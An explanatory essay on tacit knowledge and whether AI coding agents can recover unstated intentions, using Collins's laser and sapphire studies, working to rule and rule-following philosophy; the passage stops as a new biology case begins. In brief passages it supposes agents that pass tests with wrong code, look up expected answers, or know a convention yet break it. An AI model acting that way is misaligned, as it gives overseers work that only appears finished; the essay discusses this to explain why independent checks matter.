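# Can AI agents recover intentions that organizations never wrote down?

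## What instructions leave out and what recovering it would involve

An unwritten intention is a purpose, constraint or convention that governs how someone should carry out an instruction but that no document states. People rely on such intentions whenever they ask for something, mostly without noticing, and whoever does the work fills them in from experience. AI agents, which are language models that act on a computer instead of only answering questions, now do more and more of this work, and they usually start a job without that experience. How much they can work out for themselves therefore matters to anyone who delegates to them. The question is also related to an older dispute in philosophy and sociology about how much of what people know can be put into words.

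Working to rule shows what happens when staff follow written rules without the unwritten understanding of how to apply them. Staff in a dispute with their employer obey the rule book to the letter, and the workplace slows down or stops. British railway unions told their members to do this in 1972, and the dispute reached the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)* (1972). One rule required staff to satisfy themselves that the engine was in order. A driver who takes long enough over this check can hold up a railway without breaking the rule's wording. The court nevertheless found a breach of contract. Lord Denning held that the rules must be "construed reasonably", in line with how railwaymen had applied them in practice. Lord Justice Buckley added that a worker can keep to the letter of an agreement and still break it by defeating its commercial purpose.

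The rule book did put the purpose in writing. Another rule required staff to make every effort to keep the trains working and to prevent avoidable delay, but the unions passed over it in their reading. Drivers still had to judge for themselves how to balance the two rules, deciding how much inspection was worth the delay it caused on a particular engine on a particular morning.

### Knowing more than one can tell

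The standard account of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). For example, most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it.

Skills work the same way. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, writes out the rule by which a cyclist stays upright. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, with a radius r that grows with the square of the speed v and shrinks as the angle grows:

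r ∝ v²/α

A tilting cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve, which must be four times as wide at twice the speed and half as wide at twice the tilt. The physics is sound, but nobody learns to ride from this formula, because a learner cannot measure the angle and work out the radius while falling over. Millions of cyclists keep their balance without ever having seen it.

Polanyi also cited an experiment. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for several years and accepted it in 1960. The experiment supports the modest claim that people can learn something without being able to report it. But a craft or profession involves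 much more than associating a syllable with a shock, and for those Polanyi relies on examples and argument.

He claims more broadly that explicit knowledge "must rely on being tacitly understood and applied". Someone who has memorised a driving manual without ever seeing a car still has to match its words to pedals and levers, and then practise until they can drive without concentrating on the text. Driving instructors do manage to teach, but Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that a lesson which depends on the pupil's intelligent effort has not defined what the pupil must do. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to say.

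Thornton points out that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can put all of the knowledge into words at one time, or that parts of it can never be put into words. The difference matters to an organization deciding whether to write better documentation. Tacit knowledge here covers both cases. People use it and can pass it on by personal contact, but they either haven't put it into words or can't.

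### Why a longer rule book does not close the gap

The sociologist Harry Collins, drawing on Wittgenstein, argues that writing more rules can never fully solve the problem of working to rule. "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application," he writes, as quoted by Thornton. Collins's example is a request to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way. Nearly everyone writes 10, 12, 14, but "in the same way" permits other continuations. In a chant, the right one is "who do we appreciate?" Even the more exact instruction "add a 2" could produce 82, 822, 8222, if someone adds the digit 2 to the end of each number.

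Saul Kripke gave the argument its best-known form, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose someone has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both hypotheses. Citing a general rule for addition does not help, because the sceptic can interpret that rule's words in an equally deviant way. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild" but argues that the record of past sums does not refute it.

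Programmers face a milder version of this problem. A program's tests cover finitely many inputs, so any number of different programs can pass them all, including one that just looks up the expected answers.

Instructions do work. Thornton thinks Collins makes too much of the regress, and cites Wittgenstein's own reply that the possibility of a doubt does not mean that anyone did doubt, or could. People with the same schooling write 10, 12, 14 without choosing among interpretations. The argument establishes something narrower, which I think even Collins's critics would accept.

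A written rule works because its reader and writer already share a practice. Adding text makes the rule depend less on that practice but never removes the dependence, so the question for an AI agent is how much of the practice it has learned.

### Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins began studying tacit knowledge by watching physicists struggle to copy a laser from published papers. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a later study of a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, lists five kinds of knowledge that one laboratory can pick up by visiting another. These apply fairly easily to software, for example to a programmer who has just joined the team that maintains an online shop's payment program.

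- Concealed knowledge is what people keep back on purpose, or leave out because a publication has no room for it. The team does not write down the amounts at which its fraud check reacts, for fear that the document will leak.
- Mismatched salience arises when two people attend to different things, so that one does not think to explain and the other does not know what to ask. The program handles all money in whole pence. The newcomer asks about the database, never about units, and writes a function that returns pounds.
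- Ostensive knowledge needs pointing, demonstrating or feeling. A colleague can sit beside the newcomer and say "there, that pause is too long" while the checkout page loads, and no paragraph about smoothness would do as well.
- Unrecognized knowledge is a habit that matters although nobody realises it. The team always releases new versions on Tuesday mornings. Releases work because a weekly job has cleared out old data the night before, but no one has made the connection, and the newcomer simply copies the habit.
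- Uncognized knowledge is ability that people exercise without knowing how, as they form sentences in their native language. An experienced programmer gives a function a name that colleagues understand at once, and could not state a procedure for finding such names.

Collins labels the last kind "uncognized/uncognizable" because philosophers disagree about whether science will one day explain all such abilities, and he leaves the question open. The other kinds can become explicit sooner. Through contact, people learn what others concealed or forgot to mention, and with better understanding they can state an unrecognized habit as a rule. Sometimes a "turnkey" method removes the need to know. For example, if the payment team writes a script that clears the old data before every release, nobody has to remember about Tuesdays.

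In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced this list with three kinds of tacit knowledge, divided by what keeps people from writing the knowledge down. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as he puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. It includes secrets and mismatched salience. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as in balancing on a bicycle or typing without looking at the keys. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. The three usually occur together and feel alike to someone who lacks the knowledge, so our newcomer cannot tell from the gap itself whether a colleague could fill it with one sentence.

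Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, so a machine could acquire both. He thinks they cannot do this with collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

According to *Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Collins argued that computers would never drive cars through traffic to a destination, since doing so takes social knowledge. Driverless taxis now do this in several cities, which challenges that boundary. A defender of the category could answer that driving needs less social knowledge than Collins supposed, but then the category is little help in predicting which tasks a machine will fail at.

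Collins has also changed his position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that language models undergo something much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did. He argues that they still lack its primary stage, in which a small child learns speech and moral concepts from a family, but he allows that later technology might supply an equivalent. In his scheme, people learn professional conventions much later, during higher education and apprenticeship. For a payment program, it may be a more pressing problem that, as he also points out, specialist groups develop their shared understandings largely face to face, in conversations that a model trained on text did not take part in.

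Thornton objects to the 2010 scheme on different grounds. Collins suggests that cycling is "not quite so tacit after all" if a fast enough robot could balance by Polanyi's formula. Thornton finds it odd that a robot elsewhere should affect whether a human cyclist's knowledge is tacit, and concludes that Collins has confused knowledge of a task with the task itself. The objection is useful here because a machine may learn to do a job well while the people who used to do it still cannot write the instructions.

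### Coding agents and four questions

Software is a good place to study this because programmers leave so much in writing. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges a software task finished. It works in a repository, which holds a project's code and the history of its changes. Most repositories also contain tests, small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. The agent's work typically ends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. A maintainer, someone responsible for what enters the repository, accepts or rejects it. Many projects add a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that describes the project's rules and conventions to agents. A particular job may also have a specification, a written statement of what the work must and must not do.

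Whether an agent recovers an intention that none of these documents states depends on four things, and it can fail at any of them.

An agent can recover an unwritten intention by reading only if it left a trace that an outsider could read, such as code, edit history, review comments or chat. The payment team's Tuesday releases are visible in the history. The pause that a colleague pointed to on a screen left no trace, so an agent can't recover it by reading.

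To read the trace correctly, the agent has to do intent inference, which means estimating what someone wants from what they say, do or leave behind. Kripke's sceptic has shown why this is hard. A long run of Tuesday releases fits both the rule "release on Tuesdays" and the rule "release after the old data has gone". The two rules give different release dates only when the job that clears the old data runs late.

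An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can look for it. The newcomer who returned pounds could have found the convention on almost any page of the code, but had no reason to look. The same thing happens with an underspecified instruction, one that leaves open which action the speaker wants, on what object, or how far the action may extend. "Clear out the old customer records" might mean archiving or deleting, and might or might not include the backups. An agent that notices the ambiguity can search the repository or ask, but otherwise it settles on one reading without knowing that there was another.

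An agent may understand an intention and still not act on it. The railwaymen of 1972 knew what the inspection rule was for, but worked against that purpose on their unions' instructions. An agent may likewise describe a project's convention accurately when asked and then break it in the code it writes, perhaps because the tests pass either way. Someone has to check the agent's work to find this, because questioning the agent will not reveal it.

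## Building a laser from published papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the ability to build a laser spread from one Canadian laboratory to others in North America and Britain. The case is a good test of how much of a skill documents can convey. Collins watched trained physicists struggle to copy the laser even though they had the published papers, and nobody doubted that the device could work, because other people had one running.

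### The laser and the laboratories

A gas laser passes an electric current through a gas, whose molecules absorb energy and release it as a beam. Denser gas can give a more powerful beam, so in the late 1960s many laboratories tried to raise the pressure. But above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, the current usually stops spreading evenly through the gas and jumps across in a spark-like arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up. It also sent the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. This design is called the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser.

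Origin first ran the device early in 1968 and had a better version by the autumn, but both stayed classified for two years. A journal then rejected Origin's first article, which the referee did not find particularly interesting. Origin held a news conference, and most British scientists heard of the laser in January 1970 from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "Plywood Laser", named after the plywood box that held one version. A formal article followed in June.

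The equipment was not large or very expensive, costing between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Anybody who had already built the simpler "pin-bar" version could make another in a few days. The later "double discharge" version, which prepares the gas with a weaker discharge before the main pulse, might take several weeks because some parts were hard to machine.

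In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He asked each one for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and the literature. He found no more. The seven were a defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The interviews were fairly technical and usually included a tour. He used visible differences between the lasers to work out what each laboratory had learned from whom.

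Collins could also easily tell who had built a working TEA laser. When it was pointed at something, "the thing would smoke or burst into flames", he recalled in the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018). A beam was enough to show success, but failure on a given day proved little, since one scientist told him that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five.

### What visitors learned that readers did not

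Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from Origin, the laboratories with working lasers had learned from a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff moving between them. Of the twelve main transfers he mapped, four involved someone moving for a long period. Second-hand contact did not seem to help. Scientists twice described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

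The evidence in the 1974 paper is less clear-cut than Collins suggested in 2018, when he called this "a very clean result". Laboratories often failed even after visiting a successful one, and had to go back or telephone again. The evidence that they needed this contact is not decisive either, because a physicist who could telephone someone with a working laser had little reason to persevere with the papers, and perhaps few gave them a full trial. Collins allows that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything, since Grimbledon and a French laboratory built a double discharge laser no more than six months after Origin. He also describes the field as "untypically suitable" for his argument, because it was new and the scientists had learned little of its craft during their training.

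The individual failures are more informative than the count. One British group, which was too new to the field to be in Collins's sample, built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, and they gave up because they could not explain why.

An episode at Origin suggests how an exact copy of a laser can fail. A scientist there realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer. Inductance is a circuit's tendency to resist changes in current, and it affects how quickly a pulse can pass. Builders at the time thought the transformer's inductance insignificant, and the scientist recognised its importance only from previous experience. A visitor could have spent all day with that laser and a fully cooperative owner without writing down anything about the transformer, and the owner could not have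 listed its inductance as a requirement in a paper.

People can get around this kind of ignorance by copying. Collins later wrote that early builders reproduced the short top lead of existing lasers, a wire whose inductance also mattered, without knowing why it should be short. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this is hardly tacit knowledge, since no one seems to have known anything about the lead. Thornton seems right about the word "knowledge", but the copied lasers still worked. A coding agent that follows a pattern in existing code may likewise preserve a feature whose importance nobody has noticed, and may lose that feature if it tidies up the pattern.

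### Equations and a banister rail

One model of the double discharge laser needed electrodes with specially curved faces. The laboratory that had developed it gave others equations for the curves, known as Rogowski profiles, and the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had roughed out the shapes with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

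The laboratory that failed had sound equations but didn't know how closely it had to follow them. An equation doesn't show this, because it defines a curve exactly whether or not exactness matters. Knowing it would have made the job easier, because the instructions were more exact than the laser needed, whereas people usually think of unwritten knowledge as extra requirements that a document leaves out.

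A specification can do the same when it gives a precise figure without defining how precise the result must be. Suppose the online shop's specification requires a sales report at 2 a.m., but the manager only wants it before staff arrive. An agent that takes the time literally might rearrange several other jobs so that the report runs at exactly 2 a.m.

Some later documents were better. One article included scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a tool to shape the electrodes. It also stated the tolerances, the permitted departures from the given dimensions. An American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from the article was unsure whether to believe these tolerances, and began by telephoning the article's authors to check them. After the call, the laboratory decided to use graphite instead of aluminium and to send the machining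 out. Collins published before he knew how the attempt ended.

### Could not tell and would not tell

Physicists left some things out of their papers on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that an article contains enough to prove its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist complained of "pseudo publications", which look like full articles but keep something back. The early papers were mainly claims to have done something first, so their failure as instructions is weak evidence about what a paper could teach if its authors tried.

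Laboratories were more polite about secrecy in person. No one reported being refused a visit outright, and nearly every laboratory told Collins that anybody could look round. Some hosts then showed visitors only part of the equipment. Others answered questions but volunteered nothing, a tactic that scientists admitted to only when Collins pressed them on technical detail. One claimed always to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins attributes this secrecy mainly to competition, since small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and overtake them. Grimbledon was well ahead of the other British laboratories and had the least to lose, so it became the country's main source of help.

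Collins's interviews show that people could talk freely and still withhold a good deal, but retellings sometimes leave this out. Cowan and van de Paal (2000), for example, suggest in *Innovation Policy in a Knowledge-Based Economy*, a report for the European Commission, that the inventors had apparently hidden nothing deliberately, because they were willing to talk to other scientists.

The transformer is a clear case of "could not tell", and the half-shown equipment is a clear case of "would not tell". The host who answers only what visitors ask is harder to classify. This host could explain the crucial detail, but can withhold it this way only because visitors do not know which question to ask. An honest host who had never thought of the detail would also fail to mention it, and visitors could not tell the two hosts apart.

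In his reply to reviewers, Collins later classed much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge as relational, meaning that they could have stated it, at least a bit at a time. In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, Lynch (2013) thinks that secrets and similar cases deserve more attention than Collins gives them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Someone setting up a coding agent can get facts from colleagues who had withheld them or forgotten to mention them. Asking colleagues won't turn up a fact that nobody has noticed, although a working example may contain it.

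### The cost of writing things down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) question whether "tacit" is the right word for much of this. Kimble sets out their argument in detail in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. Cowan and his colleagues separate knowledge that people have put into words from knowledge that they could put into words but haven't, and they set aside as "not very interesting" whatever nobody could articulate. They argue that whether people write down the rest depends on "the perceived costs and benefits". They add that observers often see tacit knowledge where a group has a written code that its members know so well they never look at it.

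Writing knowledge down can take considerable work. Kimble explains that someone has to develop the concepts and vocabulary, settle disagreements, and then keep the document consistent as people add to it. This work is most worthwhile when the practice is stable.

Much of the laser story fits this account. In 1970 builders were still trying out different designs, and authors had reason not to help their rivals. The unusually detailed article came later. When there was money in sharing, Origin and another government laboratory gave full engineers' drawings to the firms that had bought rights to the laser. But they also kept consulting for those firms, which suggests that the firms still needed the experts even with good drawings.

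Collins would probably concede a good part of the objection, since he had already said that much of the builders' knowledge was relational. His best reply is the example of the transformer. People can judge whether something is worth writing down only if they have noticed it, and nobody was going to document a quantity that everyone considered insignificant. He could also cite his point about rules for applying rules, which Kimble reports in another form: a codebook must either be self-explanatory or rely on another codebook. Other economists object too. In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) insist on separating knowledge about the world from skill.

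Collins's interviews do not show how much of the gap came from the effort of writing things down, how much from rivalry and how much from ignorance. The proportions matter because making writing easier would reduce only the part due to effort.

### When nobody agrees what success looks like

For his doctorate, Collins wanted to compare the laser with more controversial science, including the search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. The physicist Joseph Weber said his apparatus was detecting them. Collins recounts in Fetz and Collins that, while driving across Nevada after his interviews, he realised he could not write up the comparison. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector of that kind should register what Weber said he was registering or nothing at all, so Collins could not tell which detectors worked. After about twenty minutes of despair, he saw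 that the physicists had no agreed way to tell either.

In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) calls this the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves exist, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether it should be registering waves. When a second laboratory finds nothing, critics can conclude that there was nothing to find, while Weber can conclude that the second detector was badly made. The laser avoids this circle because everybody accepts the beam as proof that the laser works.

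An obvious way out is calibration, which means feeding the detector a known signal and seeing whether it responds. Physicists did this with electrostatic pulses. In a note on the chapter, Collins answers that someone could still dispute whether an electrostatic pulse acts on the detector as a gravitational wave would, and that Weber could have defended his case for longer by rejecting the test. The philosopher Allan Franklin published a long criticism, "How to Avoid the Experimenter's Regress", in 1994. Collins replied that he had never said replication was impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational. On his account, calibration settles a dispute only if both sides accept the substitute signal.

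Pinch, in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this argument and the laser study. In the laser study, a laboratory either has the knowledge or lacks it, and whether its laser works shows which, whereas in the dispute over detectors, physicists have to agree on who counts as competent. Both can hold if the regress applies only where people disagree about what success would look like.

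Both situations occur in software. Everyone can see when the payment program crashes, but a new function that returns pounds where the team expects pence may run without errors on its own. An agent that has misread the convention may also write a test that expects pounds, and the function will pass. Because the function and the test share the same mistake, exposing it takes something independent of the agent's reading, such as older code that breaks when it receives pounds or a colleague who knows the convention.

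## Repeating a Russian measurement of sapphire

For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and nobody in the West could match them. Collins interviewed the physicists who tried to repeat the work, and watched a group at Glasgow University succeed in the summer of 1999. People who copied the laser badly knew they had failed because they got no beam, but a badly done measurement of sapphire still gives a believable number. The experimenter has to decide how much of that number is due to the crystal and how much to mistakes.

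### Why physicists wanted a crystal that rings

A crystal rings when struck, as a bell does. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing fades. If the crystal vibrates f times a second and starts with amplitude A₀, its amplitude after t seconds is

A(t) = A₀ · exp(−πft/Q)

The crystals in Collins's study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency the vibration takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size if Q is 4 × 10⁸, and less than five minutes if Q is 5 × 10⁷. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, but he seems to have read Q itself as a number of seconds.)

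The Moscow team, led by Vladimir Braginsky, reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Before the summer of 1999 the best Western value was about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had all tried to do better. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) gives the Russian record as 3 × 10⁸, which is still about six times that Western value.

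The physicists cared about Q because they were building detectors for gravitational waves. These detectors use lasers to measure tiny movements of mirrors, and heat makes the mirrors tremble, which can hide a signal. In a mirror with a high Q, most of this trembling stays close to the frequencies at which the mirror naturally rings, so less of it falls in the lower range where the physicists look for signals. The detectors then under construction had mirrors of fused silica, a very pure glass. Sneddon's 2001 Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Investigations of Internal Mechanical Loss Factors of Test Mass Materials*, reports a Q for sapphire almost ten times that of the best silica samples.

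No one can measure the crystal alone, because it has to hang from something. Braginsky and Mitrofanov (2002), in *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire*, add up the losses like this:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(material) + 1/Q(surface) + 1/Q(support)

If a crystal could reach 4 × 10⁸ by itself but an experimenter measures 5 × 10⁷, seven eighths of the loss comes from elsewhere, such as the thread, the clamp or the remaining air.

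Mistakes therefore nearly always lower the reading. An experimenter is unlikely to feed energy into a crystal at exactly the right frequency by accident, so a high reading is convincing unless someone cheats, which Collins thinks would have been very easy. A low reading is harder to interpret because crystals differ. Western physicists could not rule out that Moscow's crystals were special ones made for military use, since the early Russian work had been connected with missile guidance, and the Russians apparently did nothing to clear this up.

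### The exchange of visits

After several failures of their own, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. A Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q.

Checkhov left behind a piece of Russian sapphire that was supposed to reach 10⁸. The Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying to get that figure. They hung the crystal in 20 different ways and measured each arrangement at several air pressures, but their best value was about 2 × 10⁷, below what other Western groups had already managed.

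When the Glasgow group emailed Checkhov about the problem, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence of events almost as disproof. The group accepted the explanation and carried on.

Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. In mid-June they measured a Q above 10⁸, the first in the West. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which counts against the idea that only Russian crystals were good enough. Collins reported that by September a member of the group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Sneddon's thesis gives 2.59 × 10⁸ for one sample, the highest Q measured outside Russia at that point.

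Tacit knowledge may not explain all of this, because both the crystal and the group's technique changed between the failures and the success. If the notebooks were right, the three weeks and 20 suspensions went into a crystal that could never have given the expected value, and the failures came from an ordinary factual mistake. The success with American sapphire is better evidence that technique mattered.

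An Australian group also briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. Collins covers this in one sentence and doesn't mention whether the Australians had been in touch with Moscow. If they hadn't, visits were useful for learning the technique but not necessary.

The result mattered less for detectors than the physicists had hoped. Sapphire expands with heat about thirteen times as much as fused silica, and Mitrofanov and colleagues explain that the resulting losses make it unsuitable for mirrors at room temperature. The Japanese detector KAGRA uses sapphire mirrors, but cools them. The ringing test did not reveal this problem, because that kind of loss is negligible in the vibration the physicists were measuring. They wanted a quiet mirror, but had spent years measuring a proxy for it.

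### What the Glasgow group learned by watching

The crystal, a cylinder a few centimetres long, hangs at its middle in a loop of thread held by a clamp above it. The experimenters pump the air out of the chamber, set the crystal ringing with an electric field, then switch the field off and use a laser to track how the ringing decays. A useful reading takes about 20 minutes for a good crystal and a minute or so for a poor one.

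The table sorts several things Checkhov did differently from his hosts into the five kinds of tacit knowledge. It follows Collins except in the last row, which he does not classify.

| What Glasgow had done | What Checkhov did | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Hung the crystal on threads about as long as those in a full-scale detector | Used the shortest thread he could | Concealed or mismatched salience |
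| Pumped for about two and a half hours before every run | Pumped for half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Knew that the clamp mattered | Adjusted it repeatedly by minute amounts | Ostensive |
| Used steel piano wire | Used fine Chinese silk, keeping polished tungsten for the final measurement | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
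| Used a commercial laboratory grease | Used lard or grease from his own skin, in an amount he judged by experience | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Tended to accept a value that came up several times in a morning | Went on varying the set-up for days | Mostly mismatched salience |

Collins found no sign that uncognized knowledge passed between the groups, since they already shared the general language and habits of physics.

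The short thread is a good example of mismatched salience. A stretched thread has natural frequencies, and if one of them is close to the crystal's, energy drains into the thread. These frequencies are further apart in a short thread, so an experimenter is less likely to choose a bad length by accident. Glasgow's choice was also sensible, given what the mirrors were for. Braginsky, Mitrofanov and Panov had published a drawing of a very short suspension in an English-language book in 1985, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a rough diagram.

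The 1985 book also recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal, and suggested pork fat, but the right amount was hard to convey in writing. A Glasgow physicist whom Collins calls Ericson explained that too much grease lets the crystal wobble, while too little makes the thread stick and slip. He judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal.

Checkhov applied the grease in two ways. In one, he greased a thick Italian thread with lard, wiped it and hung the crystal from it, which left a thin track of grease. He then hung the crystal again with the fine silk lying in the track. In the other, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that some people's skin worked much better than others', so their notebook has entries such as "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

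Collins writes that there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat. That seems too strong, since a laboratory could weigh the thread before and after greasing it. Weighing probably took more effort than judging by eye and trying again, and this is the sort of effort that Cowan, David and Foray had in mind. Some of the knowledge was written down. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer* has a table of the effect of a grease layer on Q, and Braginsky and Mitrofanov's slides from 2002 list suitable thread materials, the best length and the need for grease, but not the amount.

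The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, thought that "the thing that we learned most of all was patience". Before Checkhov came, the group would have been tempted to accept a result as the crystal's Q if several runs agreed. But a bad suspension can lose the same amount of energy every time, so agreement between runs shows only that the set-up is consistent. Checkhov changed the set-up slightly and measured again.

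### Believing the result before seeing it

The Glasgow group became convinced of the Moscow result within a few days of arriving in Russia, although they saw no high readings there. Collins attributes this to how carefully the Russians worked and the impression they made as people. Donald told him that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't".

Donald also had a reason that an outsider can assess more easily. Checkhov would predict that a change to the apparatus would make the reading worse, and when the group tried it, the reading got worse. The group had checked many of these small claims before they could check his large one.

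Collins argues that the group kept trying to repeat the result because they already trusted it, whereas people usually think of replication as a source of trust. In a summary of the study, Collins goes further and calls trust "an essential pre-requisite" for passing on tacit knowledge. The case better supports the weaker claim that trust kept the group trying, especially if the Australians succeeded without a visit.

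How long a group should keep trying also depends on how hard the measurement is. Suppose, for illustration, that if the Moscow result is genuine, each new suspension has an independent one-in-twenty chance of showing it. The chance of twenty failures in a row would then be about 36% (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). After those failures, a group that started out 90% sure of the result should still be about 76% sure, while a group that started at 50% should have fallen to about 26%. But if a genuine result would show up in half of all suspensions, the chance of twenty failures would be about one in a million, and even the group that started at 90% should stop believing it.

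The same trust would have kept the group working if the claim had been false. They were protected because errors in this experiment rarely push Q upwards. Trust affected how long they kept trying but was unlikely to produce a high reading by itself.

### Reporting how hard something was

Scientific papers rarely mention how many attempts a result took. Collins suggests that they should, in what he calls a "second order measure of skill", an idea he developed earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. In his made-up example, the experimenters report that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs with different set-ups, at roughly a day per run. They add that success with a new sample now usually takes about seven runs of two hours each, though it may take from one to 13. A diagram shows the number of runs for each of the last ten samples.

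The early figures help a newcomer decide how long to persist before doubting the result. The later ones show whether the task stays difficult after someone has learned it. Collins says the sapphire measurement is like golf, which stays difficult, rather than cycling, which becomes easy. He concedes that under present conventions, authors who admitted to such difficulties would look weak.

No one could learn what to adjust from a report like this. But if patience was the main lesson, a few lines in a paper could have conveyed a good part of it, provided the Glasgow group believed the figures. The group might then have needed less from the visits than Collins's account suggests.

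Software teams could write something similar for an agent. As an illustration, suppose the online shop wants an agent to add refunds for orders that customers paid for in two currencies. With invented numbers, the team's note might contain the following:

- A programmer who knew the payment program needed three weeks and 11 versions to get the first refund of this type right.
- Similar changes now take about three versions, with a range of one to six, and testing each version takes 40 minutes.
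- Of the last ten versions that passed every test, four were still wrong, usually because of rounding.

A software team would need a count of the versions that passed but were wrong, and Collins's example has no equivalent. A physicist can fairly safely keep trying until Q is high, because mistakes lower Q. But a mistake in software can leave every test passing, so an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass may stop at a wrong version. The note would include a warning to check the rounding before declaring the job finished.

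The team could collect some of these numbers from the repository, where the edit history and review comments show how many versions a change went through. These counts would leave out attempts that programmers discarded before saving anything, so the work would look easier than it was.

### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins describes four ways in which a procedure that depends on unwritten knowledge can become routine. Contact between people can reveal what they had concealed or overlooked, as it did with the short threads. Better understanding can turn an unnoticed habit into a stated rule. A "turnkey" method can replace the skill, and Collins thought the sapphire measurement was heading this way. The skill can also spread without being written down, as more people learn it from those who already have it. For example, the physicist who went from Glasgow to Stanford presumably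 took along some feel for the right amount of grease.

A procedure can therefore become routine while its documentation stays incomplete. This is most likely when a skill spreads through a team by personal contact, because once everyone can do the job, nobody has much reason to notice that the instructions are inadequate. An agent that starts from those instructions, like the Western physicists with the 1985 book, may be told to use grease but not how much.

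Turnkey methods help an agent more directly because it can use them without learning the skill. But an agent that runs the payment team's clearing script without knowing its purpose may remove the script when someone asks for faster releases.

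## Failed replications in biology, manufacturing and psychology

When a team cannot repeat a published result, the result may be wrong, or the team may have lacked some know-how that the paper left out. Physicists could be confident that a failed copy of the laser was the builder's fault, because other people had a working one. Few replications have a working example like that. Missing know-how is a convincing explanation when someone can name the missing step and show that the result appears once the step is done correctly, but otherwise it may be only an excuse.

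### Stirring and rocking breast tissue

*Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes a case that meets this standard. Two American laboratories, one on each coast, were studying the types of cell in the human breast. Both used a machine that sorts cells by the fluorescent antibodies attached to them. Their methods, chemicals and tissue seemed identical, but each laboratory kept getting its own pattern of cells and could not reproduce the other's.

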